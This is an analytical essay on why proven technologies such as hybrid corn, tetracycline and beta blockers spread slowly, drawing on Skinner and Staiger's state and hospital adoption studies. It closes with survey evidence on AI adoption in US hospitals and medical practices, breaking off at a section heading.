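# Slow adoption of proven medical treatments as a precedent for AI: the work of Skinner and Staiger

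## How hybrid corn and beta blockers spread

Jonathan Skinner and Douglas Staiger are economists at Dartmouth College who study why hospitals and regions adopt effective medical treatments at very different speeds. Their main example is the beta blocker, a cheap, off-patent drug that reduces the demands on the heart. By the mid-1980s researchers had strong evidence that giving it after heart attacks saved lives, yet it took about two decades to become routine in American hospitals. Their 2005 paper, *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers*, compares this delay with older research on how farmers adopted hybrid corn. In 2015 they published a model of hospital adoption, *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care*. Neither paper discusses artificial intelligence, but one inference from the beta blocker delay is that evidence that an AI system works in a clinic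 may be of little help in predicting when most clinics will use it.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its potential users once it is available. The share of users usually follows an S-curve over time, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Someone forecasting the spread of a new technology can start from a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The forecast depends mostly on which cases are chosen, because the histories below differ in length by more than a factor of ten.

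### Hybrid corn in two Iowa communities

Breeders make hybrid corn by self-pollinating plants for four or more years, which produces weak inbred lines, and then crossing those lines. Some of the crosses yield more than ordinary "open-pollinated" corn, which the wind pollinates in the field. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut experiment station proposed a double cross (a cross between two crosses), which made the seed practical to produce. In 1925, a year before he founded the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, Henry A. Wallace correctly predicted that a revolution in corn breeding would arrive within 10 or 15 years.

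The rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities about when and why they had switched to hybrid corn, and published the results in 1943. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook of the field, calls theirs the most influential diffusion study ever made. All but 2 of the 259 farmers adopted the seed between 1928 and 1941, but only 10 percent had done so by 1933, and 40 percent by 1936. The early adopters had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling, and made more trips to Des Moines.

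The typical farmer first heard of hybrid corn from a salesman but credited his neighbors with persuading him. Rogers reports that farmers took an average of about nine years to decide to plant it after first hearing of it; *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, an Iowa State publication, gives an average of seven. A farmer usually began with about one acre and waited another three or four years before planting all his corn with hybrid seed. The number of farmers who have tried a technology therefore greatly overstates how much of the work is done with it.

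In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross called the seed's acceptance extremely rapid compared with that of other scientifically approved farm practices, although some farmers used it ten years or more before others.

### Griliches and the logistic curve

The economist Zvi Griliches asked why whole states differed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his Chicago dissertation, fitted an S-curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 states. He used the logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when written as

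ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

Here P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, K is the ceiling at which that percentage settles, and t is time in years, counted from 1940. The constant a shifts the curve earlier or later, and b measures how fast farmers switched. The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of acreage already converted to acreage still to convert. That ratio grows by the same factor every year. Growth in P is proportional to both P and its distance from the ceiling, so it is slow at either end and fastest in the middle. With b equal to 1 and a ceiling of 100 percent, use goes from 12 percent to 27, 50, 73 and 88 in successive years. With b equal to 0.5, the same climb takes eight years instead of four.

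A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting date. Griliches used the date when an area reached 10 percent of its ceiling, which is t = (−2.2 − a)/b, since ln(0.1/0.9) is about −2.2. He reasoned that by then the seed had passed the experimental stage and farmers could buy it in commercial quantities. The table gives his estimates for five states. The last column is calculated from his values of b.

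| State | Year at 10% of ceiling | Speed (b) | Ceiling (K) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

Georgia's farmers account for only a small part of the state's delay in adopting hybrid corn. On these estimates, Georgia reached the 10 percent mark about 12 years after Iowa and the halfway point of its climb between 14 and 15 years after Iowa, so slower acceptance added only about two years. Hybrid corn was, in Griliches's phrase, "an invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, largely because the length of the growing season changes with latitude, and good hybrids for the South did not appear until the middle 1940s. Griliches checked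 his 10 percent dates against yield tests showing when hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties in each area. The two sets of dates ranked the areas in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93.

Profit explained much of the remaining differences. Seed companies entered the densest corn markets first. Hybrids raised farmers' yields by about 15 to 20 percent everywhere, so land that already yielded well gained more bushels per acre, and farms with more corn gained more in total. The yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm accounted for about two thirds of the variation between states in the speed of acceptance. Adding a government index of farmers' standard of living did not significantly improve the explanation.

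The curves may be somewhat smoother than actual adoption was. Griliches reported that the Department of Agriculture had in effect told its state statisticians to smooth doubtful figures with a growth curve, though he read their correspondence and judged the effect small. The economic historian Richard Sutch raised a more serious difficulty in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008). Griliches's sources for the 15 to 20 percent advantage dated from 1940 or later, after Iowa's farmers had begun to switch. Hybrids did nearly always yield more in the Iowa field trials of 1926 to 1940, but Sutch argued that as late as 1936 they offered no clear economic advantage. He attributed early adoption to a sustained campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Wallace, who was by then its secretary and still had a financial interest in Pioneer. Later adopters switched because one hybrid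 withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936 conspicuously well.

Griliches had conceded that he had no data on advertising, so his regressions cannot test Sutch's argument. If Sutch is right, the first Iowa farmers to plant hybrid corn did so before the case for it was clear, which makes it a poor example of people being slow to adopt something proven.

### The dispute with the rural sociologists

Griliches ended his dissertation with a few remarks on "sociological" variables such as education and social status. He wrote that they might predict which farmer would adopt hybrid corn first, but that they tended to cancel out across regions and over the long run. He added that with a little ingenuity he could redefine 90 percent of them as economic variables.

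The sociologists A. E. Havens and Everett Rogers replied in *Rural Sociology*. They argued that the main force behind adoption was the "interaction effect", by which farmers who have adopted a practice influence those who have not. They also quoted Eugene Wilkening, who had observed in 1953 that if money were the only consideration, farmers would adopt a practice as soon as someone demonstrated its advantages. Wilkening noted that there was instead a long delay, and that the people with the most to gain were often the last to adopt.

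Skinner and Staiger judge the outcome of the exchange to be mixed. The sociologists tried to overturn Griliches's statistics, but their figures supported him once he corrected them for inflation. They had a stronger case with hybrid sorghum, which spread more among farmers who had already adopted hybrid corn than where it was most profitable. In 1962 Griliches partly conceded, writing that if one broadened profitability to allow for differences in information and in attitudes to risk, one could bring it "as close to the 'sociological' approach as one would want to".

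This concedes Wilkening's point that those who gain most will not necessarily adopt first, because profitability now includes what a farmer knows and how much risk he will bear. Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2007) note that many economists nevertheless continued to treat the 1957 study as a refutation of the sociologists. The corn data could not have settled the dispute. Griliches observed that poor corn land and poor people went together in most of the United States, so either could explain slow acceptance. A sharper test needs a technology whose users gain or lose almost no money by adopting it, and some medical treatments meet that condition.

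### Tetracycline

In the classic medical study, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel traced how doctors in four Illinois towns began to prescribe tetracycline, then a new antibiotic. Skinner and Staiger, summarizing the 1966 book on the study, report that nearly 90 percent of the doctors used the drug within 17 months. Doctors with more ties to colleagues, through a hospital or a group practice, started earlier. Use among doctors who took little part in the local medical community still trailed by roughly 15 percent at the end of the period.

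Coleman and his colleagues attributed this to social contagion, with doctors learning from one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalysed the data in *Medical Innovation Revisited* and argued that Coleman's group had mistaken the effects of aggressive marketing for contagion. Skinner and Staiger answer that the reanalysis used a measure of marketing that was the same for every doctor, so it cannot easily explain why some doctors moved before others. Their reply is fair about the order of adoption, but marketing may still have set the overall pace, which matters more for a forecast.

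### Beta blockers after 1985

Doctors already prescribed beta blockers for other conditions, so the innovation, as Skinner and Staiger note, was to give a familiar drug to heart attack patients. In 1985 Salim Yusuf and colleagues reviewed the trials and concluded that treatment for perhaps a year after leaving hospital had proven value, and that for many patients it could cut deaths by about 25 percent. In 1996 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates American health plans, adopted beta blocker use as a marker of quality. In 2000/01, some sixteen years after the review, only 69 percent of suitable patients in the median state received the drug (68 percent in Skinner and Staiger's later paper).

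The last stage of adoption was faster. In 2007 the physician Thomas Lee wrote a "eulogy" for the beta blocker quality measure in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The committee was retiring the measure because nearly all eligible patients in the plans it rated now received beta blockers, so the score no longer separated good plans from bad ones. Public reporting of the scores probably helped. But use was rising throughout, and there was no comparison group without reporting, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much it helped.

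Beta blockers spread much more slowly among doctors than tetracycline had. Skinner and Staiger stress that doctors had almost no financial reason to prescribe beta blockers and faced no obvious penalty for neglecting them. Two other differences seem important, though neither study tested them. Companies have little reason to send out salesmen for an off-patent drug that costs about 20 cents a dose. The benefit is also hard to see, because a doctor can't tell which of the surviving patients would have died without the drug. An Iowa farmer, by contrast, could plant an acre of hybrid seed beside his old corn and compare them at harvest. Rogers lists being easy to try and easy to observe among the attributes that speed adoption.

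### What later trials found

Beta blockers became less valuable for many patients after 1985, so slow adoption does not by itself show that a doctor was behind.

Yusuf and colleagues had called long-term treatment after discharge proven, but Skinner and Staiger discuss a different use, treatment within 24 hours of admission. COMMIT, a trial in China published in 2005, tested very early treatment on 45,852 patients. Half received the beta blocker metoprolol, first by injection and then as tablets, and half received a placebo. Deaths in hospital were almost equal, at 7.7 percent with the drug and 7.8 percent without. For every 1,000 patients treated, the drug prevented about five repeat heart attacks and five episodes of a lethal heart rhythm, but it caused about eleven more cases of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can no longer pump enough blood for the body.

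Three more recent trials tested long-term treatment in patients whose hearts still pumped well or nearly well after the attack. Cardiologists judge this by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out.

- REDUCE-AMI (2024) enrolled 5,020 patients, most of them in Sweden, with an ejection fraction of at least 50 percent. Over a median of three and a half years, 7.9 percent of those on beta blockers died or had another heart attack, against 8.3 percent of those not on them, a difference well within chance.
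- REBOOT (2025) randomized about 8,500 patients in Spain and Italy with an ejection fraction above 40 percent. Deaths, new heart attacks and admissions for heart failure came to 22.5 per 1,000 patient-years with the drug and 21.7 without.
- BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) randomized 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark with an ejection fraction of at least 40 percent. Here the drug did help: 14.2 percent of treated patients died or had a major cardiovascular event, against 16.3 percent of the others. Most of the gain came from fewer new heart attacks (5.0 percent against 6.7), and deaths barely differed.

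The three trials did not all agree, but none found anything like a 25 percent fall in deaths. The most likely explanation is that other treatments had changed. Most patients in the older trials had no reperfusion, which restores blood flow to the heart with clot-dissolving drugs or by opening the artery with a balloon. Their heart attacks left large scars, and scarred muscle is prone to the fatal rhythms that beta blockers suppress. Prompt reperfusion leaves less scarring, and newer drugs prevent some later attacks. Even if beta blockers still cut deaths by a quarter, they would save fewer patients when fewer are likely to die. They would save 10 of every 100 patients if 40 would otherwise die within a year, but only one in 200 if 2 of every 100 would.

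None of this excuses the hospitals of the 1990s, because many of their patients resembled those in the older trials. The recent trials also do not cover patients with badly weakened hearts, for whom the case for the drug remains strong. But the recent trials do illustrate a problem that critics of diffusion research call pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation. In medicine, the right level of use can fall while actual use is still rising towards the old target. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003), a critique of how American farm advisers used diffusion theory, notes that Rogers came to list this bias among the field's faults.

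### Where the clock starts

Any base rate drawn from these histories depends on the start date chosen for each. An older case, which Rogers and Skinner and Staiger all cite, extends the range of delays further. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy; by the middle of the voyage, 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy. The British Navy adopted citrus juice in 1795, 194 years later.

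| Innovation | From | To | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline, Illinois towns | Introduction | Nearly 90% of doctors | 17 months |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | 10% of acreage | 90% of acreage | About 4 years |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Jones's double cross, 1918 | 90% of acreage, 1940 | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn, whole US | 0.1% of acreage, 1933 | 96% of acreage, 1960 | 27 years |
| Beta blockers, median US state | Review of trials, 1985 | 69% of suitable patients, 2000/01 | About 16 years |
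| Citrus juice, British Navy | Lancaster's voyage, 1601 | Navy adoption, 1795 | 194 years |

Adoption times for hybrid corn alone range from 4 to 27 years. A single history, such as that of the beta blocker, can refute a general claim, for instance that doctors quickly adopt whatever is cheap and proven, but it is not enough to estimate a probability, partly because nobody chose these cases at random. Writers on diffusion retell the scurvy story because the delay was so extraordinary, and Ryan and Gross chose hybrid corn in part because it was so extraordinarily successful. It is also impossible to separate the effects of causes that arrived together from one history, as the salesmen, the droughts and the better seed did in Iowa. Griliches warned in 1957 that his numerical results would not transfer to other innovations, but he thought his method might. He estimated separately when a usable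 version reached each place, how fast people there accepted it, and at what level its use would settle.

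## What Skinner and Staiger measured in states and hospitals

In their 2005 paper, Skinner and Staiger applied Griliches's method to a second farm technology, the tractor. They then asked whether the states that had been late to adopt new farm technology were also late to adopt home computers and beta blockers.

### Four technologies in the same states

For hybrid corn, Skinner and Staiger used the year each of Griliches's 31 states reached 10 percent adoption, which ranged from 1936 to 1948. For tractors, they fitted the same curve to the share of farms with a tractor from 1920 to 1959 and got dates from 1916 to 1947. For computers, they used the share of people with one at home in a 1993 government household survey, which ranged from 14 to 44 percent. For beta blockers, they used the share of suitable heart attack patients who received the drug within 24 hours of admission in 2000/01, which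 ranged from 50 percent in the lowest state to 86 percent in the highest.

States that were late to plant hybrid corn gave beta blockers to fewer of these patients some 60 years later. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in one account for about a third of the variation in the other. The link between corn and tractors is not very surprising, since a farmer who gains from one will often gain from the other. Iowa was also ahead in home computers, but farmers bought computers early to track yields and livestock. Neither explanation applies to the link between corn and beta blockers.

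Good hybrids reached the South last, so part of the −0.57 correlation could reflect the many differences between the South and the Midwest other than people's willingness to adopt new things.

### Social capital, schooling and money

To find out what the slow states had in common, Skinner and Staiger used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measures by a few unobserved common causes, called factors. They used fourteen measures for each state, some of them from the records of 2.5 million heart attack patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over. Two factors were enough, since a third added little. The table gives the correlation of the main measures with each factor.

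| State measure | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Social capital index | 0.97 | −0.14 |
| Education index, 1990s | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| High school graduation rate, 1928 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Beta blocker use, 2000/01 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Home computers, 1993 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Year hybrid corn reached 10% | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Year tractors reached 10% | −0.92 | −0.16 |
| Deaths within a year of a heart attack | −0.82 | 0.20 |
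| Income per person, 2000 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Population density, 2000 | −0.35 | 0.89 |
| Medicare spending per heart attack patient | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Social capital is the strength of ties and trust in a community. The political scientist Robert Putnam and a colleague measured it with an index that averages voter turnout, newspaper circulation, the number of nonprofit organizations, membership in associations, and survey answers about trusting other people. States that scored high on the index adopted all four technologies earlier or more widely, and fewer of their heart attack patients died.

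Income and medical spending are associated mostly with the second factor, which is only weakly related to adoption. California and New York spent 40 to 60 percent more per heart attack patient than Indiana and Oregon but had slightly worse patient outcomes.

Each additional 10 percentage points of beta blocker use was associated with a death rate 1.2 percentage points lower, somewhat more than the trials suggest the drug alone would achieve. Skinner and Staiger infer that states where doctors prescribed more beta blockers were also quicker to adopt other good treatments.

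It is hard to see how high school graduation rates in 1928 could affect what cardiologists prescribed in 2000, since every doctor has at least 20 years of schooling. Skinner and Staiger conjecture that people in some states exchange information more often, through networks or other social activities, and that education and social capital are both associated with this. But they write that they "cannot and need not make any claims about causality".

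I put limited weight on the exact correlations. The factor analysis rests on 31 states, none of them in New England or west of the Great Plains. The social capital index and two measures of schooling were among the fourteen inputs, so the first factor was likely to be close to whatever those three share. Most of the data behind the index come from the 1970s to the 1990s, long after farmers had switched to hybrid corn, so the index can help explain when states adopted the corn only if differences between states had persisted for half a century.

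### Fast and slow hospitals

The hospital study, a working paper in 2009 and a journal article in 2015, examined adoption by individual hospitals rather than states. Heart attacks suit this kind of study because survival is easy to measure and nearly everyone who survives the initial attack goes to a hospital. Patients usually go to the nearest one, so they rarely choose a hospital for its quality.

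Skinner and Staiger had Medicare records for 2.8 million heart attack patients from 1986 to 2004. For 1994/95 they also had chart reviews of treatment at 2,999 hospitals. They again used factor analysis, this time to combine each hospital's use of aspirin, beta blockers and reperfusion within 12 hours into a single score, and sorted the hospitals into fifths by that score.

| 1994/95 | Fastest fifth | Slowest fifth |
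|---|---|---|
| Patients given aspirin | 90% | 65% |
| Patients given beta blockers | 66% | 31% |
| Patients given reperfusion within 12 hours | 22% | 15% |
| Major teaching hospitals | 45% | 6% |
| For-profit hospitals | 4% | 17% |

These figures count all heart attack patients, including some who should not have had a beta blocker. The state figures for 2000/01 count only suitable patients, so the difference between the two sets does not measure progress over the 1990s.

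The score mostly reflects use of the two cheap drugs. In the working paper, Skinner and Staiger report that the score had a correlation of 0.87 with beta blocker use but only 0.30 with reperfusion. Beta blocker use and reperfusion were almost unrelated to each other (0.03), so a hospital that was quick to adopt one was not generally quick to adopt the other.

After adjustment for age, sex, race, other illnesses and the type of heart attack, patients at the fastest fifth of hospitals were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be alive a year later than patients at the slowest fifth (3.3 points in the working paper). This gap is nearly a third of the improvement in survival between 1986 and 2004. Skinner and Staiger also calculated the expected gap by multiplying the differences in the use of each treatment by its benefit in clinical trials. They got 3.9 points, of which the working paper attributes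 2.2 to beta blockers, 1.5 to aspirin and 0.2 to reperfusion.

The two numbers are reasonably close, but I find it a little odd that the observed gap is the smaller one. The fastest hospitals included many teaching hospitals, which were presumably better in other ways too, and that should have widened the gap. Perhaps the drugs did less for elderly patients in ordinary hospitals than for trial patients. Nobody assigned hospitals to be fast or slow, so we can't tell from the data how much of the 2.7 points came from these three treatments.

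The slowest hospitals reached any given survival rate roughly five to ten years after the fastest, and they were not catching up. The spread in survival between hospitals, measured by the standard deviation, was 4.3 percentage points in 1986 and 4.2 in 2004.

### How small differences in speed produce long lags

Skinner and Staiger's model explains how hospitals could all improve and yet stay the same distance apart. Each hospital has a diffusion rate, p, which is the share of the remaining gap to full use that it closes each year. Suppose p is 0.10. In the first year the hospital gives a new treatment to 10 percent of suitable patients. In the second it adds a tenth of the remaining 90 percent, which makes 19 percent, and so on. After n years, use is

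1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.10, this comes to 65 percent after ten years and 88 percent after twenty. If p is 0.05, it comes to 40 percent after ten years and 64 percent after twenty.

If beta blockers began to spread in 1985, the model puts their use in 1995 at 65 percent in the fastest fifth of hospitals and 40 percent in the slowest fifth. The actual figures were 66 and 31 percent. The model's estimate is close for the fastest hospitals but too high for the slowest, which would need a p of about 0.036. Skinner and Staiger had to choose the starting dates (1975 for aspirin and 1992 for reperfusion), so the rough agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

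In the model, use grows fastest in the first year and then slows, rather than following an S-curve, because the gap is widest at the start and no hospital has to wait for others to go first. The model may be adequate for comparing hospitals ten years into the spread of a drug, but it poorly describes the early years of anything that starts slowly, as hybrid corn did.

The lag comes from adding up many treatments. Skinner and Staiger assume that one new treatment appears each year and that all are equally valuable. The frontier is the result a hospital would get if it had fully adopted every effective treatment available, so it moves ahead by one step a year. A hospital's lag is the number of years by which it trails the frontier, and it settles at

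(1 − p) / p

This gives a lag of 9 years if p is 0.10 and 19 years if p is 0.05. In the first case, a year's advance in the frontier puts the hospital 10 years behind, and the hospital then closes a tenth of that distance, which returns it to 9. In the second, the hospital falls from 19 years behind to 20, then closes a twentieth of the distance and returns to 19. Both hospitals improve as fast as the frontier does, so the gap between them stays at ten years.

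Lags grow quickly as p falls. Going from 0.20 to 0.10 adds five years, and going from 0.10 to 0.05 adds another ten.

In the model, each hospital picks its own p. Faster adoption takes money and effort, for instance to set up computer systems that remind doctors to prescribe a drug, run quality improvement programs, or attract better doctors with higher pay. Each further increase in speed takes more than the last. The benefit is the value of the extra lives saved by being closer to the frontier. Skinner and Staiger discount this benefit, partly because the hospital would have adopted the treatment eventually anyway. The hospital speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the discounted benefit.

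A slow hospital must therefore either find faster adoption very expensive or put a low value on its patients' survival. Skinner and Staiger calculated that if a year of life is worth $100,000 and each doctor treats ten heart attack patients a year, moving up by one fifth in the ranking must cost the equivalent of $11,200 per doctor per year. That is a lot for a step as simple as prescribing aspirin, and they acknowledge that it may look implausibly high. They inferred this cost from the delay rather than observing it, so it can't also explain the delay.

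### Stents, tigers and tortoises

Drug-eluting stents, however, spread quickly. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, and the drug-eluting type has a coating that makes the artery less likely to block again. US regulators approved this type in April 2003, and in 2003–2004 it already made up 59 percent of the stents that hospitals in the study used.

Even among the slowest fifth of hospitals the share was 52 percent, against 62 percent among the fastest, a gap of 10 points compared with 35 for beta blockers. These figures exclude hospitals that placed no stents at all, which included many of the slowest. The study did not test why the gap was smaller, but it was probably because cardiologists already knew how to place a stent and were already paid for it, so they only had to choose a different one. The manufacturers also had strong reasons to promote the new stent.

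Skinner and Staiger also used the stent data to see which hospitals had become faster or slower to adopt treatments since 1994/95. They called hospitals that rose from the slowest fifth to the fastest "tigers", after the fast-growing Asian economies, and hospitals that fell from the fastest fifth to the slowest "tortoises".

| Fifth in 1994/95 → fifth in 2003–2004 | One-year survival, 1994/95 | One-year survival, 2003–2004 | Gain (points) |
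|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest → fastest ("tigers") | 65.5% | 71.0% | 5.5 |
| Slowest → slowest | 65.2% | 69.1% | 3.9 |
| Fastest → fastest | 68.4% | 71.9% | 3.5 |
| Fastest → slowest ("tortoises") | 68.6% | 70.1% | 1.5 |

The model predicts this pattern. Hospitals that kept their speed improved at about the same rate whether they were fast or slow, while those that sped up improved more and those that slowed down improved less. The difference between tigers and tortoises would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. But a hospital that hires better managers may well adopt new stents and also improve in many other ways, so the stents may not be what saved the extra patients.

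### Two kinds of adopting hospital

So far, Skinner and Staiger have placed hospitals on a single scale from fast to slow. A single scale no longer worked when they added three treatments of more doubtful value.

Skinner and Staiger measured the use of lidocaine, a drug for dangerous heart rhythms, in heart attack patients. By the late 1980s doctors agreed that it could increase deaths in uncomplicated cases, yet about 20 percent of patients still received it in 1994/95. They also measured the use of bypass surgery and angioplasty (opening an artery with a balloon) more than 12 hours after a heart attack. Both are expensive, and at the time the evidence supported them only for some patients.

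When Skinner and Staiger analyzed all six treatments together, they found two separate factors. They call hospitals that scored high on the first factor "smart". These hospitals were quick to give aspirin and beta blockers, and half of them were major teaching hospitals. They call hospitals that scored high on the second factor "aggressive". These hospitals did more procedures and gave lidocaine to 32 percent of patients, compared with 11 percent at the lowest-scoring hospitals. They gave beta blockers to fewer patients than the lowest-scoring hospitals did (41 percent compared with 51), and only 11 percent of them were major teaching hospitals.

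One-year survival was 2.6 percentage points higher in the smartest fifth of hospitals than in the least smart fifth, but only 0.9 points higher in the most aggressive fifth than in the least aggressive. Knowing which new treatments work seems to have mattered more for patients than adopting new treatments quickly. Some hospitals were fast without that knowledge, so speed alone is an incomplete measure of a hospital.

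### Why doctors delayed

Economists' standard reasons for sensible people to adopt a new method slowly don't explain why highly educated doctors failed to prescribe aspirin. Those reasons are that people may be waiting for the price to fall, unable to borrow, or good at the old method.

Skinner and Staiger think very little pushed doctors to change. Patients did not know about the drugs and had no reliable information on hospital quality, so a slow hospital did not lose patients to a faster one. They also think organization mattered, and cite research in which good management and respected colleagues who championed beta blockers made a large difference. Finally, they suggest that doctors may have lacked knowledge, because reading about a practice isn't always enough and they may need to learn it from colleagues.

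This is plausible, but Skinner and Staiger did not measure market pressure or management in their own data, and they could not see which doctor made which decision. In the working paper, they say it remains a puzzle why individual doctors should need a manager or a respected colleague to persuade them to use aspirin. The results also cover only heart attacks, for which the evidence was unusually good, in patients aged 65 and over. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Technology Diffusion in Health Care* (2011), includes their caution that the estimates are sensitive to how the model is specified.

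Evidence from a different practice suggests that stronger financial pressure would not have been enough. In *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*, Sacarny (2018) studied whether hospitals recorded patients' conditions in more detail when they were paid to do so. After a 2008 reform, a hospital could raise its Medicare revenue by more than 2 percent just by always specifying the type of heart failure. Hospitals collected only about half of this money, according to *Technological Diffusion Across Hospitals* (2016), an earlier summary of the research. The main obstacle was that hospitals wanted the revenue but depended on doctors to supply the details. Hospitals that collected more of the money also tended to have better heart attack survival and to use more of the cheap, effective treatments. I read this as support for the organizational part of Skinner and Staiger's explanation, and as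 a reason to doubt that weak markets explain most of the slow adoption.

### Overconfident adopters

Doctors' beliefs also influence their decisions, along with training, peers, money and lack of time, according to *Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes*, a review of recent research by Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2026). Skinner and Staiger studied beliefs in later work with Diego Comin, another Dartmouth economist, on why some hospitals adopt new treatments so fast.

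In *Overconfidence and Technology Adoption in Health Care*, Comin, Skinner and Staiger (2022) studied implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart when its rhythm fails. In 2005 a large trial found that the devices improved survival in certain patients with heart failure, and Medicare soon began to pay for them in patients who had never had a cardiac arrest. In an earlier draft, *Misperception and Technology Adoption* (2018), they reported that use nearly doubled between 2002 and 2005, from 0.12 to 0.23 new devices per 100 Medicare enrollees, and then fell to 0.15 by 2013. In Terre Haute, Indiana, it rose from 0.12 to 0.55 in two years, while in Seattle and Manhattan it stayed low throughout.

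The design separates doctors' perceived skill from their actual skill. In the model, doctors implant a defibrillator whenever they expect the patient to benefit, so the rate of use reveals their perceived skill. Patients' outcomes also depend on actual skill. Overconfident doctors will implant devices in patients who stand to gain little or nothing, and their results will be worse. To measure results, Comin and colleagues used a registry of 253,613 Medicare patients who received a defibrillator between 2006 and 2013.

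Patients in the areas that used the device most were slightly more likely to die, after adjustment for how ill they were. The correlation was weak, at 0.15 for deaths within one year and 0.11 within two. The hospitals where use had grown fastest up to 2005 later cut back the most. In the 2022 version, biased perceptions account for two thirds of the variation in use between hospitals (nearly three quarters in the draft), and a variant of the model in which doctors learn about their own bias accurately predicts the decline in use after 2006.

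"Overconfidence" is a slightly narrow name for what they found, because the model can't separate doctors who overrate their own skill from doctors who overrate the device. The registry contains only patients who received a defibrillator, so it does not directly show how they would have fared without one.

The obvious rival explanation is profit, since defibrillators are expensive and hospitals earn money from implanting them. Comin and colleagues reject it because they think doctors who knowingly overused the device for profit would have had nothing to learn and little reason to stop. I'm not fully convinced, because they mention in a footnote that Medicare cracked down during these years on hospitals that billed for patients outside the guidelines, which would have given a profit-seeking hospital a good reason to cut back too. They answer that the crackdown did not affect their adjusted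 death rates, but it could still have caused some of the fall in use.

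## How fast AI has been taken up in health care

In 2022 the economists Goldfarb and Teodoridis concluded in a Brookings Institution article that health care had adopted very little AI. They based this on job advertisements, few of which asked for AI skills. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues agreed in the *Introduction* to a conference volume on AI in health care, writing that adoption "has lagged other industries". But Goldfarb was one of those colleagues, and they cited his earlier work with Teodoridis as their evidence.

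Job advertisements show which hospitals hire people to build or run AI, but not which ones buy it ready-made. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 percent of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Still, use was probably low in 2022. *AI Adoption in US Hospitals Statistics* (Laurent, 2026), a review for a consultancy, cites a study in which 18.7 percent of hospitals used AI that year for any of five operational tasks, such as staffing and scheduling.

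### Surveys of hospitals and doctors

The best hospital figures come from a yearly survey in which the American Hospital Association asks whoever knows most about each hospital's information technology. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed the 2025 answers from 2,203 hospitals. They estimate that 81 percent of hospitals used some form of AI. They also estimate that 77 percent used generative AI, which writes text, and about two thirds used predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of being readmitted. A hospital counted as a user if it reported any such tool, however few of its staff used it.

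Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown very fast since 2024, though a little more slowly than the headline numbers suggest. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) reported that 31.5 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2024, counting only tools built into the health record. On that definition, the 2025 figure is 61 percent rather than the headline 77 percent. They had predicted from hospitals' own plans that about half would be using it by the end of 2025, so even the lower figure exceeded their forecast.

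The survey is a poor guide to the trend in predictive AI. Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals with predictive AI built into the health record rose from 66 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024, but Richwine and colleagues put it at 57 percent in 2025. It's unlikely that so many hospitals removed their software. Part of the drop probably arose because Chang's group left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine's group counted them as non-users.

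In a smaller survey covering 2026, a market research firm questioned executives at 120 health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management). It found that 75 percent of the systems were using at least one AI application, up from 59 percent in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. The 75 percent figure is lower than the hospital association's figure for a year earlier, so the measured adoption rate depends on who answers and what they are asked.

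The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. It announced in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, that 81 percent "use AI in their practices", up from 38 percent in 2023. In the full results, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81 percent is the share reporting "any awareness or use", including 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who used at least one of 17 listed tools was 72 percent, compared with 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023, so use nearly doubled, mostly after 2024. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39 percent). Only 17 percent used AI to help with diagnosis.

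### Insurance claims

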